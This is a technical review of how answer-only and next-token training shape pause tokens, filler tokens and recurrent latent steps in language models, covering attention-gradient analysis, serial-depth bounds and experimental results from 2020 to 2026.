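# What answer-only training teaches pause tokens, filler tokens and recurrent latent steps

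## Three ways to add computation, and what a loss on the answer can reach

Pause tokens, filler tokens and recurrent latent steps give a language model more computation before it answers, without having it write out reasoning. The work on filler tokens grew out of a question about chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Chain of thought improves accuracy on most benchmarks, but the written steps change two things at once by breaking the problem into parts and lengthening the computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked how much of the benefit remains when a row of dots replaces the steps.

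All of these methods leave open what the model computes in the added steps. Training pushes the model towards good answers or good predictions of ordinary text, so it learns to do useful work in the added steps only if that work improves those outputs. A model may therefore have room for a helpful computation but never learn to do it. It may also benefit from the extra steps while researchers are unsure what, if anything, it computes in them.

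### From tokens to a prediction

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The usual design, the transformer, turns each input token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state or hidden vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which mixes in information from other positions. At each position, attention computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of vectors from those positions. A causal mask excludes later positions. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, an output layer converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

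During training, a loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct tokens. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss and computes a gradient for each number that contributed to it. The gradient is how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if that number increased slightly. The training program then moves the model's parameters slightly against their gradients. A computation with no path to the loss gets no gradient.

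In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) pointed out a constraint in this design. By the time the model predicts token K + 1, it has computed exactly K vectors in each layer, one for each token so far. A hard ten-token question therefore gets the same amount of computation as an easy ten-token question.

### Dummy tokens, continuous thoughts and loops

The simplest way to add computation is to lengthen the input. Goyal and colleagues append M copies of a pause token to a question of K tokens and ignore the model's output until it has processed the last copy, so each layer operates on K + M vectors instead of K. The pause token is a new vocabulary entry with a learnable embedding (the vector that represents the token at the first layer's input). All copies share this embedding, which added 1,024 numbers to a model of a billion parameters. A filler token also lengthens the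 input, but it is an ordinary token with no relevant content, such as a dot or a counting number, placed between question and answer.

Continuous thoughts also extend the sequence, but with vectors that the model has just computed. Normally the output layer turns the last-layer vector into a token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. With continuous thoughts, the last-layer vector itself becomes the next input, and the model generates no token in between. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe this method in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* and credit it to a 2024 proposal by Hao and colleagues.

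A recurrent-depth model runs one block of layers several times with the same weights, without adding tokens to the sequence. Each pass through the block is a loop. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with two layers that take in the text, a block of four that repeats, and two that produce the prediction. The block starts from random noise and at every loop receives its own previous output together with the embedded text, so the question stays available throughout. With 32 loops, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers while storing only eight.

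### Width and depth

These additions differ in how much parallel width and serial depth they give a model. Parallel width is the number of positions the model can compute on at once in each layer. Serial depth is the number of operations it can perform in sequence, each using the result of the last. A toy model with two layers and a five-token question shows the difference, if one operation means one layer processing one position.

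| Setting | Operations in total | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| No extra steps | 10 | 2 |
| Three dummy tokens | 16 | 2 |
| Three continuous thoughts | 16 | 8 |
| Both layers run four times | 40 | 8 |

With dummy tokens, layer 2 at any position can use layer 1's output from earlier positions, but layer 1 can't use layer 2's output, even from an earlier position. A hundred more dummies would therefore add 200 operations but leave the longest chain at two. Three continuous thoughts take exactly as much computation here as three dummies, but they have to be computed in order. Each thought is produced by passing the previous vector through both layers, and then enters layer 1 itself, which gives four passes through the two layers in sequence.

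Width suits work that splits into independent pieces. To find out whether 221 is prime, a model could in principle test one candidate divisor at each dummy position, then check at the answer position whether any of them divides 221. Depth suits work in which each step depends on the previous one, such as following references from one entry to the next in a scrambled list. Extra width helps with that kind of work only if the problem has a shortcut.

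Counting layers is a crude measure of depth because engineers can disagree about what makes up one layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network into elementary operations with at most two inputs and measure the longest path through them. Adding up n numbers then takes about log₂ n rounds, since separate pairs can be added at the same time. Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a simple cut-off function, which gives a depth of 2. The second multiplies, sums four numbers in two rounds and applies the cut-off, which adds 4. The output multiplies and sums, which adds 3 and brings the total to 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise the depth only to 11, because each of the two sums would take one more round.

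Depth also grows only logarithmically with the number of dummy tokens, because attention is a sum over positions. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T on the depth of one forward pass over T tokens. That is 4,426 for a prompt of 128 tokens and 4,434 after another 128 dummies. Ten continuous thoughts in the same model would require eleven successive passes, for a depth somewhat under 49,000. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different set of elementary operations and reaches the same conclusion. For a model with hidden vectors of 4,000 numbers, going from one token of context to a billion less than doubles the depth, whereas continuous thoughts and loops multiply it by the number of repetitions. Pfau and colleagues note that even a polynomial number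 of filler tokens leaves a transformer inside TC⁰, a complexity class of highly parallel problems.

All these figures are upper limits. Depending on how a model with 132 layers of serial depth was trained, most of those layers may do nothing useful.

### What the loss scores

Experiments with extra computation steps use several training signals, and people often cite a result from one signal as if it held for the others.

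Next-token loss is the usual pretraining loss on every real token of a text. Goyal and colleagues inserted pause tokens at random into sequences of 2,048 positions, filling a tenth of them, and summed the loss over every position whose next token was not a pause. That leaves roughly 1,840 scored predictions per sequence, across every kind of text in the corpus. The model predicts the word after a single pause from the pause's own position, so that pause receives a training signal directly. In a run of pauses, only the last one does, and the others are extra steps whose output the loss does not score. Random insertion at this rate produces mostly single pauses. Geiping and colleagues also trained on ordinary text. They drew the number of loops at random, scored only the prediction after the final loop, and ran the gradient back through no more than the last eight loops.

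Answer-only loss covers only the tokens of the answer. In finetuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task, Goyal and colleagues place a fixed number of pauses after each question and sum the loss over the target answer, so a three-token answer yields three scored predictions. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, select which tokens to score with a mask that gives the loss at each token a weight of 0 or 1. Their answer-only version sets the weight to 1 only after the word "Answer:", and their full version sets it to 1 everywhere. The full version therefore also trains the model to reproduce the filler, which teaches the format but gives no information about what the hidden vectors there should hold.

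Adding written reasoning to the training data supervises more than the answer. Pfau and colleagues trained small models to decide whether a list contains three items that sum to zero. Some training sequences had dots between the problem and the answer, and others had the sums of pairs written out there. The model also has to predict each next dot, but that is trivial. The written sums matter much more. Because the same weights process both kinds of sequence, the sums train the model directly on the partial results that the dots would need to carry. This is step supervision, which means any signal that specifies what an intermediate step should contain.

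Pfau and colleagues report that learning to use filler requires "specific, dense supervision", based on models of 34 million parameters trained from random weights on such mixtures. Goyal and colleagues report gains mostly in models trained with pauses under next-token loss in pretraining and again in finetuning. Neither result settles what a loss on the answer alone would teach a large pretrained model.

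The path of the gradient differs too. In ordinary chain of thought the model samples each token, and Sheffield and colleagues stress that no gradient crosses the sampling step back into the previous forward pass. With continuous thoughts and loops, the gradient can flow back between passes because the vector itself goes on to the next pass. The experimenter inserts dummy tokens, so they involve no sampling either, but the gradient can reach their hidden vectors only through the attention of later positions.

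### How the gradient gets to a dummy position

A layer contains several attention mechanisms working side by side, called heads. One head, seen from the position that produces the answer, is enough to show the problem. Let s_j be the score of position j, a_j the resulting weight, v_j the value vector that position j offers, and o the output of the head:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

o = Σ_k a_k v_k

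Let g be the gradient of the loss at o. A small shift in v_j moves o by a_j times that shift, so the gradient on the value is

∂loss/∂v_j = a_j g.

The score takes one more step. The loss changes with each weight a_k at the rate g·v_k. Raising s_j raises a_j at the rate a_j(1 − a_j) and lowers every other weight a_k at the rate a_k a_j. Adding up these effects gives a_j g·v_j − a_j Σ_k a_k g·v_k, which is

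∂loss/∂s_j = a_j g·(v_j − o).

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive both formulas for a single head. When several later positions read from position j, their contributions to the value gradient add up. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, equates the score gradient with a reinforcement learning update rule that makes an option more likely when it does better than the current average, which here is o. Since g points towards higher loss, a value lying further than o in the opposite direction is better than average, and gradient descent raises its score. The score gradients sum to zero across positions (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026), so any pressure to raise one position's score is matched by equal combined pressure to lower the others.

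Both formulas begin with a_j. Suppose g has length 1 and a dummy's value v_j would be quite useful, better by 2 than r, the weighted average of all the other values, so that g·(v_j − r) = −2. Because o includes a share a_j of v_j, the difference v_j − o equals (1 − a_j)(v_j − r), and the score gradient is −2a_j(1 − a_j).

| Weight a_j | Size of the gradient on the value | Gradient on the score |
|---|---|---|
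| 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.32 |

The dummy is equally useful in both rows, but its training signal differs by a factor of 200 on the value and 160 on the score. With a step size of 0.1 and everything but s_j held fixed, the weight takes about 5,000 steps to climb from 0.001 to 0.2, then about 33 more to reach 0.5.

In real training, however, nothing else stays fixed. Positions that already have substantial weight reduce the error first, and as the error falls, g shrinks for every position. An untrained dummy is also unlikely to offer a useful value. If its value is unrelated to what the answer needs, the gradient on its score changes sign from one example to the next and largely cancels. The value needs gradient to become useful, but it gets only a thousandth of g. Agarwal and colleagues describe the favourable side of this as a feedback loop in which a helpful value attracts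 more weight, more weight brings it more gradient, and the gradient makes it more helpful. When a position has very little weight, the same loop is very slow. An ignored position therefore tends to stay ignored, although it can still gain weight because a softmax weight never falls to exactly zero.

Modern optimizers only partly offset this. Adam, the most common one, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a parameter whose gradients are uniformly small, such as the pause embedding, can still receive sizeable updates. But every position in the text shares the matrices that produce scores and values, and Adam rescales their gradient only after a dummy's tiny contribution has been added to the much larger contributions of real words.

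Training also has to make identical pause tokens behave differently from one another. Fifty pause tokens enter the first layer with the same embedding. Without position information or a causal mask, all fifty would compute the same vectors, receive the same attention weight and gradient, and stay identical throughout training. Their combined effect on the answer position would be that of one dummy token with an attention score higher by ln 50, about 3.9. Position information lets the head score the copies differently, and the mask gives the fifth copy four earlier ones to attend to while the first has none. The mask alone has little effect at first because, without position information, each copy's first-layer output blends the same question average with the same dummy value, in proportions that depend only on how many copies came before. Training has to enlarge these small differences before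 each dummy can do a different part of the computation, such as handling a different divisor. Counting numbers and other varied filler start out with different embeddings.

This is a one-layer simplification. A trained transformer has dozens of layers with many heads each, and a dummy with a weight of 0.001 in one head may have a weight of 0.2 in another. The extra layers can also weaken the gradient. A dummy becomes useful only if it collects something from the question in an earlier layer, and the gradient that trains it to do so passes through a second set of attention weights, so a weight of 0.001 at the answer and 0.1 at the dummy multiply to 0.0001. In a recurrent-depth model, the output of each loop feeds straight into the next, so no attention weight can cut a loop off from the answer, but the gradient has to cross every layer of every later pass and can shrink or grow on the way.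 The same is true of the path from one continuous thought to the next.

### Testing whether a model uses its extra steps

The simplest test is to vary the number of extra steps and measure accuracy. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that the open model DeepSeek V3 answered questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" correctly 54% of the time without filler and about 72% of the time with 100 to 500 filler tokens. Such a result shows that filler affects the answer, but not that the model computes anything about the question at those tokens, because adding them also shifts the positions of later tokens and gives the model other tokens to attend to.

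That reservation matters in one case reported by Baherwani and colleagues. On four-digit multiplication without worked examples in the prompt, adding counting numbers as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%, so the gain cannot have come from work on the particular numbers to be multiplied. Accuracy can also mislead for a simpler reason. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to generate counting filler, it wrote out explicit reasoning in roughly 60% of its outputs, and discarding those outputs leaves a sample with a higher share of easy problems.

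How much the extra steps appear to help therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Removing them at inference shows how far a trained model depends on them, but a model that always saw pauses in finetuning may do badly without them just because the format is unfamiliar. A separately trained model without extra steps avoids this problem, provided it had a fair chance to learn the task; Pfau and colleagues trained their no-filler models for five times as many steps. Goyal and colleagues crossed pauses in pretraining with pauses in finetuning, so one of their models had pauses only in pretraining. Its results show how much of a gain comes from better representations in general and how much from the delay before the answer. Without such comparisons, it is easy to credit the extra steps with an improvement that came from training alone. When Baherwani and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-235B on filler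 sequences from Opus 4.5, its accuracy rose just as much without filler as with it.

Probing means training a simple classifier to predict some quantity from the hidden states at the extra steps, or applying the logit lens, which passes a hidden state through the model's own output layer to see which tokens it makes most likely. Baherwani and colleagues trained a probe on filler made of animal names. On a task of counting variables in code, it recovered the correct answer 70% of the time at layer 75, compared with 56% without filler and 20% for guessing. They add that the model may not use the information the probe finds. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that no computation took place. Brauer and colleagues point out that the logit lens cannot detect computation in the attention pattern, or in directions of the hidden state that don't affect the output layer's result.

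The transplant test directly checks whether the model uses what is stored at the filler positions. A transformer stores a key and a value for each position it has processed, and later positions attend to these. Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on 500 pairs of questions that shared the number to be added but differed in the fact to be recalled. They replaced the stored keys and values at the 100 dots of one question with those from its partner, leaving the question itself unchanged. The partner's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. On questions that add two recalled facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens most often showed the first fact produced 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole filler region, while transplanting the remaining 41 positions had little effect.

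That is good evidence that the dots held information about the particular question and that the answer depended on it. The low rate of complete swaps suggests that the answer also drew on other positions. The test does not reveal where the information came from, because a dot would pass whether the model recalled a fact there or recalled it at the question's own positions and only stored it in the dot. The conclusion also depends on which inputs the states are swapped between. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted hidden states between two kinds of filler rather than between two questions, and in the early layers this recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy between the two kinds. They caution that such states may only steer what the model computes later, without containing any part of the solution.

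## 2020 to 2023: dummy tokens at inference, in finetuning and in pretraining

### Memory tokens and thinking tokens

Researchers first added dummy tokens to transformers to provide extra storage, not extra time to compute. A transformer keeps information about a whole sentence in the same vectors that represent its individual words. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) put 10 or 20 learnable vectors, called memory tokens, in front of the input to hold such information separately. They trained German-to-English translation models, in which an encoder processes the German sentence and a decoder generates the English one. Attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so the memory tokens can collect information from the sentence that follows them. The causal mask of an ordinary language model would prevent this.

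The loss scored only the translation, and nothing specified what the memory tokens should hold. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For models with six encoder and six decoder layers, the BLEU score rose from 24.65 to 25.07 with 10 memory tokens and to 25.58 with 20. Four-layer models gained less than 0.2 points. Burtsev and colleagues concluded from attention maps that the early encoder layers copy information from the words into the memory tokens, later layers combine it there, and the decoder uses the result.

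When the researchers removed the 20 memory tokens at inference, BLEU fell to 3.87, which they took as evidence that the tokens are critical for translation. But BLEU also fell, to 7.51, when they increased the number of tokens from 20 to 30, although this removed no storage. Much of the drop in both cases probably came from an input format the model had not seen in training. A model trained without memory tokens scores 24.65, only about one point lower than the model with them.

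Memory tokens were less reliable in a model pretrained without them. Burtsev and colleagues added them to the language model BERT only while finetuning it on language-understanding tasks. With five tokens, its score rose from 65.0 to 68.0 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 62.9 to 61.3 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Later researchers used such tokens to carry information between segments of long texts and to clean up attention maps in image models, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

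In *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) inserted a special token after every word in a small LSTM's training text to give the model more computing time. They first presented these experiments in 2023. An LSTM, an older kind of network, carries a state from token to token and updates it at each one. An extra token therefore adds serial depth, which it doesn't do in a transformer, but the state also has to preserve everything relevant through one more update.

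Overall, the thinking tokens did not improve perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the real text. On mathematics problems, perplexity stayed at 19.8 with one thinking token per word and rose to 24.4 with three. On Wikipedia text, it rose from 76.8 to 82.4 with one and to 94.0 with three. Herel and Mikolov suggest that more thinking tokens make the network more likely to forget what came before them.

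Their case for thinking tokens rests on individual sentences, which they found by looking for the largest differences between the two models. One is "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263? 18", where perplexity fell from 16.8 to 13.1. The word-by-word probabilities in their appendix show that the extra tokens made the wording of the question easier to predict, but not the answer. The probability of the word "remainder" rose from 0.06 to 0.39, and the number 8922293 became about three times as likely, while the probability of the answer, 18, fell from 0.0202 to 0.0192.

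Vennam, Valente, Herel and colleagues (2024) tried the idea in transformers in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*. They finetuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. Thinking tokens lowered its accuracy from 6.30% to 4.51%, while training on written reasoning raised it to 18.7%. With batches of 512 examples and five passes through the data, the model got at most 83 updates, which is very few for learning to use a new token.

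Vennam and colleagues attribute the poor performance of thinking tokens to their shared embedding. Because the same vector is used in many different contexts, they expect its gradients to point in inconsistent directions and cancel out. In their training runs, the embedding of a single thinking token barely changed and accumulated the smallest gradient of the tokens they tracked. When they used two thinking tokens with separate embeddings, both embeddings changed clearly. But the accumulated gradient would also be small if later positions hardly attended to the token, because each gradient would then be tiny. They compared gradients but not accuracy between one and two embeddings, so it is unclear whether the second embedding made the tokens more useful.

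### Filler at inference only

Researchers studying chain of thought had a different worry, that written reasoning might improve a model's answers just by giving it more tokens to process. In that case, the reasoning may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks by replacing the reasoning with repeated ellipses. The length of this filler ranged from zero to that of the longest of 100 reasoning samples for the same question.

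The dots did not raise accuracy on any task, and accuracy dropped slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Lanham and colleagues suggest that long rows of dots may have been too unlike the model's training text. The null result is most informative on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and the dots recovered none of that gain. The other seven tasks left much less to recover, because reasoning changed accuracy by less than five points on each and lowered it on one. Algebra problems also tend to need steps done in sequence, and dummy tokens add no serial depth, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems that split into parallel parts.

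In informal experiments from the same year, models wrote out the alphabet or counted before answering. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 showed no benefit. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8k rose by about ten percentage points, for reasons that remained unclear, but it improved little or not at all on addition, greatest common divisors and quadratic sequences.

Training had not specifically rewarded these models for using filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues recount that some later large models benefit from them anyway, but in 2023 the obvious next step was to include the tokens in training.

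### Pause training

Goyal and colleagues did this in both pretraining and finetuning. If p₁, p₂, … is a pretraining sequence in which a tenth of the tokens are randomly inserted pauses, and S is the set of positions whose next token is a pause, the next-token loss is

L = Σ_{k ∉ S} −log P(p_{k+1} | p₁, …, p_k).

In the text "The cat sat down" with two pauses after "cat", the model predicts "cat" at "The", "sat" at the second pause, and "down" at "sat". The loss excludes its outputs at "cat" and at the first pause.

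Most of the pauses inserted in pretraining stand alone. If the insertion points are independent, a run of ten or more should occur only about twenty times in 200 billion tokens. Pretraining could teach the model to predict from a pause and to attend to earlier pauses, but it is very unlikely to have taught the model to spread a computation over ten of them. The model had to learn that in finetuning, where every question came with 10 or 50 pauses in a row.

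Goyal and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters on C4, a corpus of English web text. The standard and pause versions each processed 200 billion tokens, so the pause version saw a tenth less real text. They then finetuned each version with and without pauses on nine tasks, using five random seeds per task. They chose the learning rate and batch size for the model without any pauses and used the same settings for the rest, which if anything favours the baseline.

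The table shows the larger model's results as percentages, averaged over the five runs. The metric is accuracy for GSM8k, exact match with the reference answer for the next five tasks, and F1, which can give partial credit, for the last three. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for 10 pauses and the second is for 50.

| Task | No pauses | Finetuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
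|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (maths word problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 36.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 38.4 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 27.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.4 / 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 / 18.5 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 15.0 | 13.8 / 16.0 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
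| CoQA (questions on a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 / 30.3 | 31.1 | 31.3 / 31.6 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 73.9 / 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 / 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (likely next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 / 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.7 / 37.8 |

With pauses in both pretraining and finetuning, the model beat the baseline on every task except HellaSwag. Goyal and colleagues report an 18-point gain on SQuAD, though their averages give 19.5 points with 50 pauses and 15.3 with 10. Scores rose by about 8 points on CommonSenseQA and by one point on GSM8k. The GSM8k gain is hard to tell from noise, since the standard deviation across runs was 0.5 for the baseline and 0.9 for the pause model.

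Introducing pauses only at finetuning raised scores by a point or two on some tasks and lowered the average score on GSM8k and Web Questions. On SQuAD, finetuning with 50 pauses added 3.8 points, and pause pretraining without later pauses added 2.0. If the two effects were independent, combining them would have added about 6 points, but the actual gain was more than three times that. CommonSenseQA shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. On these two tasks, pretraining with pauses seems to have made the later pauses far more useful.

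The smaller model improved on six of the nine tasks, one of them only minimally. It gained up to 8 points on CommonSenseQA but, unlike the larger model, gained nothing on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues had expected a small model to need the extra computation more. They conjecture that it lacks the capacity to do enough different things at the added positions. It is hard to say more from only two model sizes.

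### How many pauses, and where

The best number of pauses depends on the task. On GSM8k, 10 pauses gave the highest accuracy, and 50 lowered it almost to the baseline. On SQuAD, 50 pauses worked better than 10. Goyal and colleagues suggest that beyond some number the pauses overwhelm the attention mechanism, but they didn't test this explanation.

They also varied the number of pauses at inference without retraining. A model finetuned with 10 pauses stayed above the baseline with as few as 5. The model that had pauses in both pretraining and finetuning did drastically worse with none, much as the translation models did without their memory tokens. The models that had pauses only in finetuning were less affected when the number changed. This may mean that they are more robust, but a model that makes little use of its pauses would also be less affected.

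The model pretrained and finetuned with pauses did worse when the pauses came before the question instead of after it. It scored 44.0 instead of 55.9 on SQuAD and 8.0 instead of 8.5 on GSM8k, though both lower scores were still above the baseline. On these tasks, Goyal and colleagues let the model attend in both directions across the whole prompt, so pauses before the question could also gather information from it.

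Two-way attention also makes it harder for a model to use 50 identical pause tokens for different computations, because without a causal mask only position information distinguishes them.

For models with pauses only in finetuning, neither putting the pauses in front nor putting them behind was better overall. On CommonSenseQA, models scored 31.0 with pauses in front, 28.8 with pauses behind and 26.9 without pauses.

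### How far to trust the gains

Goyal and colleagues report the better of the two pause counts for each task, which inflates the gains a little. This hardly affects the number of tasks on which the pause model wins, since it is still ahead on eight with either 10 or 50 pauses throughout. The size of the gains varies more. On Web Questions, the pause model leads by 0.1 points with 10 pauses and by 2.3 with 50.

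Chance differences between pretraining runs could also explain the gains, because each size had only one standard model and one pause model, and the five runs per task repeated only the finetuning. On SQuAD, however, the same pause-pretrained model scored 38.4 when finetuned and run without pauses and 55.9 when finetuned and run with 50 pauses, so such differences can't explain most of the gain there.

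The pause models also do more computation per answer. Goyal and colleagues estimate that 10 pauses after a 100-token prompt add about as much computation as two more layers in their 24-layer model, and argue that two layers would never bring 18 points on SQuAD. They did not train the deeper model to check this. The 18-point gain also took 50 pauses, which by their own formula add as much computation as 12 layers after the same prompt. A 36-layer model would be a much stronger competitor than a 26-layer one.

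The baselines were also weak. The model solved only 7.5% of GSM8k problems, and its 26.9% accuracy on CommonSenseQA was not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A weak model has a lot of room to improve, and the results don't show whether pauses would help as much in a model that already does these tasks well.

The poor results without downstream pauses suggest that the delay itself matters on SQuAD, but none of these results show what the pauses computed. Goyal and colleagues did not swap hidden states between questions or stop the pauses from attending to the question, so they could not tell whether the pauses did work specific to each question or the added positions had a general effect.

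### Why more positions could help

Goyal and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about two-layer transformers. It covers tasks where a model must combine N pairs of inputs independently and then put the N results together. Suppose the input is four numbers and the task is to add each of the six pairs and multiply the sums. The theorem assumes that each position can compute one sum per layer and hold one result. The first layer can then compute only four of the six sums, one at each position, and the second layer must multiply. Two pause tokens provide positions for the other two sums.

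In general, a two-layer transformer with L inputs can handle at most L pairs without pauses. With N − L pauses it can handle N, up to a limit set by the number of parameters in its attention module, which determines how many different pairs the module could select. In a large model, that limit is far greater than the length of a typical prompt, and pauses give the model positions at which to use the spare capacity. Goyal and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice questions, where a model might compare every option with every piece of evidence before choosing.

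The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, as they acknowledge. If a hidden vector can hold several results, a deeper model can compute some of the sums in one layer and the rest in the next, without pauses. Their model had 24 layers, so it may have had enough positions without pauses. The largest gain also came on SQuAD, where the prompt includes a whole passage and already provides many positions, although a longer passage may also require more comparisons. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

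### Does ordinary pretraining make models too quick?

Finetuning alone gave no reliable gain, so Goyal and colleagues conjectured that standard pretraining biases a model to be "quick" in its computations. In ordinary text the model has to predict the next word at every position, so it never learns to delay part of its computation. The results from the four combinations fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the model had too little practice with pause tokens.

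Pause pretraining involved about 20 billion pauses. Finetuning on SQuAD took 10,000 steps with 256 examples each, or 128 million pauses at 50 per example. Finetuning on PhysicalIQA took 600 steps with 32 examples each, or fewer than a million pauses. Because an ignored dummy token gets little gradient, a model might need far more than this to learn to use one, even without any bias towards quick computation.

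One way to separate the two explanations is to give a standard model much more training with pauses. Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Catch Your Breath*. They took Google's Gemma models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, which had ordinary pretraining, and trained them further on C4 with one to three pauses after every token. They computed the loss only on the prediction after the last pause. With three pauses, the larger model reached a perplexity of 10.36, compared with 10.67 after training on the same text without pauses. The three runs in each condition differed by no more than 0.002.

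The finetuning by Galashov and colleagues is closer to pretraining in scale. One pass through their 6.4 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, with three pauses after each token, contains about 39 billion pauses, roughly twice as many as Goyal and colleagues used in pretraining. A model pretrained without pauses can therefore learn to benefit from them later, under the same kind of next-token loss. If ordinary pretraining creates a bias towards quick computation, enough further training can overcome it.

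Galashov and colleagues also changed the method, so the amount of training may not be the whole explanation. They gave the first, second and third pause separate embeddings, so the pauses no longer started out identical. Consecutive pauses shared one position number, and pauses came after every token instead of at rare random places. They suggest these changes might explain why finetuning worked for them and not in the earlier study.

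### Whether the gains held in later work

Galashov and colleagues also pretrained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from scratch on C4. With three pauses after every token, it again reached lower perplexity than the baselines without pauses, so the benefit of pause pretraining carried over to a model about twice the size of the original. The replication was not fully independent, since Vaishnavh Nagarajan co-wrote both papers. Lower perplexity on web text is also a different result from an 18-point gain on SQuAD.

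Three pauses per token also quadruple the length of the sequence. To account for this when further training existing models, Galashov and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter baseline on sequences with four times as much real text, which takes the same amount of computation. Their own training method beat this baseline with one, two or three pauses per token. They describe plain pauses in that experiment as beating a different baseline, which was trained on the same text as the pause models and used less computation.

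Their method lets the model answer early. After each token it can predict the next word or output "don't know" and go on to a pause. Let t₁ and t₂ be the probabilities that it gives to the correct word before and after one pause, and d the probability of "don't know" at first. The loss is then

−log[(1 − d) t₁ + d t₂],

whereas plain pause training uses −log t₂. Suppose the pause makes the prediction worse, with t₁ = 0.6 and t₂ = 0.3. Plain training scores the model on 0.3. With d = 0.2, the new method scores it on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the gradient pushes d down so that the model answers sooner. When the pause improves the prediction, the gradient pushes d up.

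In the 4-billion-parameter model, this lowered perplexity to 10.13, from 10.36 with plain pauses. In pretraining from scratch, the 2-billion-parameter model's perplexity was 3.6% lower than with plain pauses. The text, number of pauses and amount of computation were the same in both cases, so a loss that scores only the final pause left some of the available benefit unused. Part of the difference may come from combining predictions made at several steps, which can help even if no single step computes anything new. But the new loss also scores the model's outputs at every pause it might use, which gives those positions a direct training signal that plain pause training doesn't provide.

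*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found that pauses after the prompt also sped up learning on a synthetic path-finding task.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report gains from finetuning alone in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, and attribute them mainly to how pauses change training. They finetuned six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems with written solutions, inserting pauses between the solution steps. The loss covered the written steps but not the pauses, so the models had much richer supervision than a final answer would provide. Their average score over five maths benchmarks was 1.7 to 6.3 points higher than with the same finetuning without pauses.

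Those averages depend heavily on AMC23, a set of competition problems so small that each problem is worth 2.5 points. Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the largest average gain, rose from 10.0 to 27.5 on AMC23 by solving seven more problems, which accounts for over half of its 6.3-point average gain. On GSM8k, the three Qwen models changed by +0.6, −1.3 and −0.4 points.

Kim and colleagues argue that a pause helps because the vector at the token before it no longer has to predict the next word and can carry other information. In ordinary training, the model's output at the full stop ending a reasoning step has to predict the first word of the next step. When a pause follows the full stop, the loss ignores that output. They tested this by finetuning a small Qwen model on synthetic maths problems and training a probe on the vector at each full stop. The probe recovered the result of the current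 step 28.2% of the time with pauses and 13.3% without. For the result of the next step, the figures were 10.4% and 6.2%.

In a second experiment, on forgetting, Kim and colleagues trained a small transformer on one family of number sequences and then on another. After the second round of training, its loss on the first family was about 6 without pauses and 1.5 with them, although both versions had learned the second family equally well. Pauses may reduce forgetting by marking the new task. The model could then tie what it learns to their presence and leave its predictions on sequences without pauses mostly intact.

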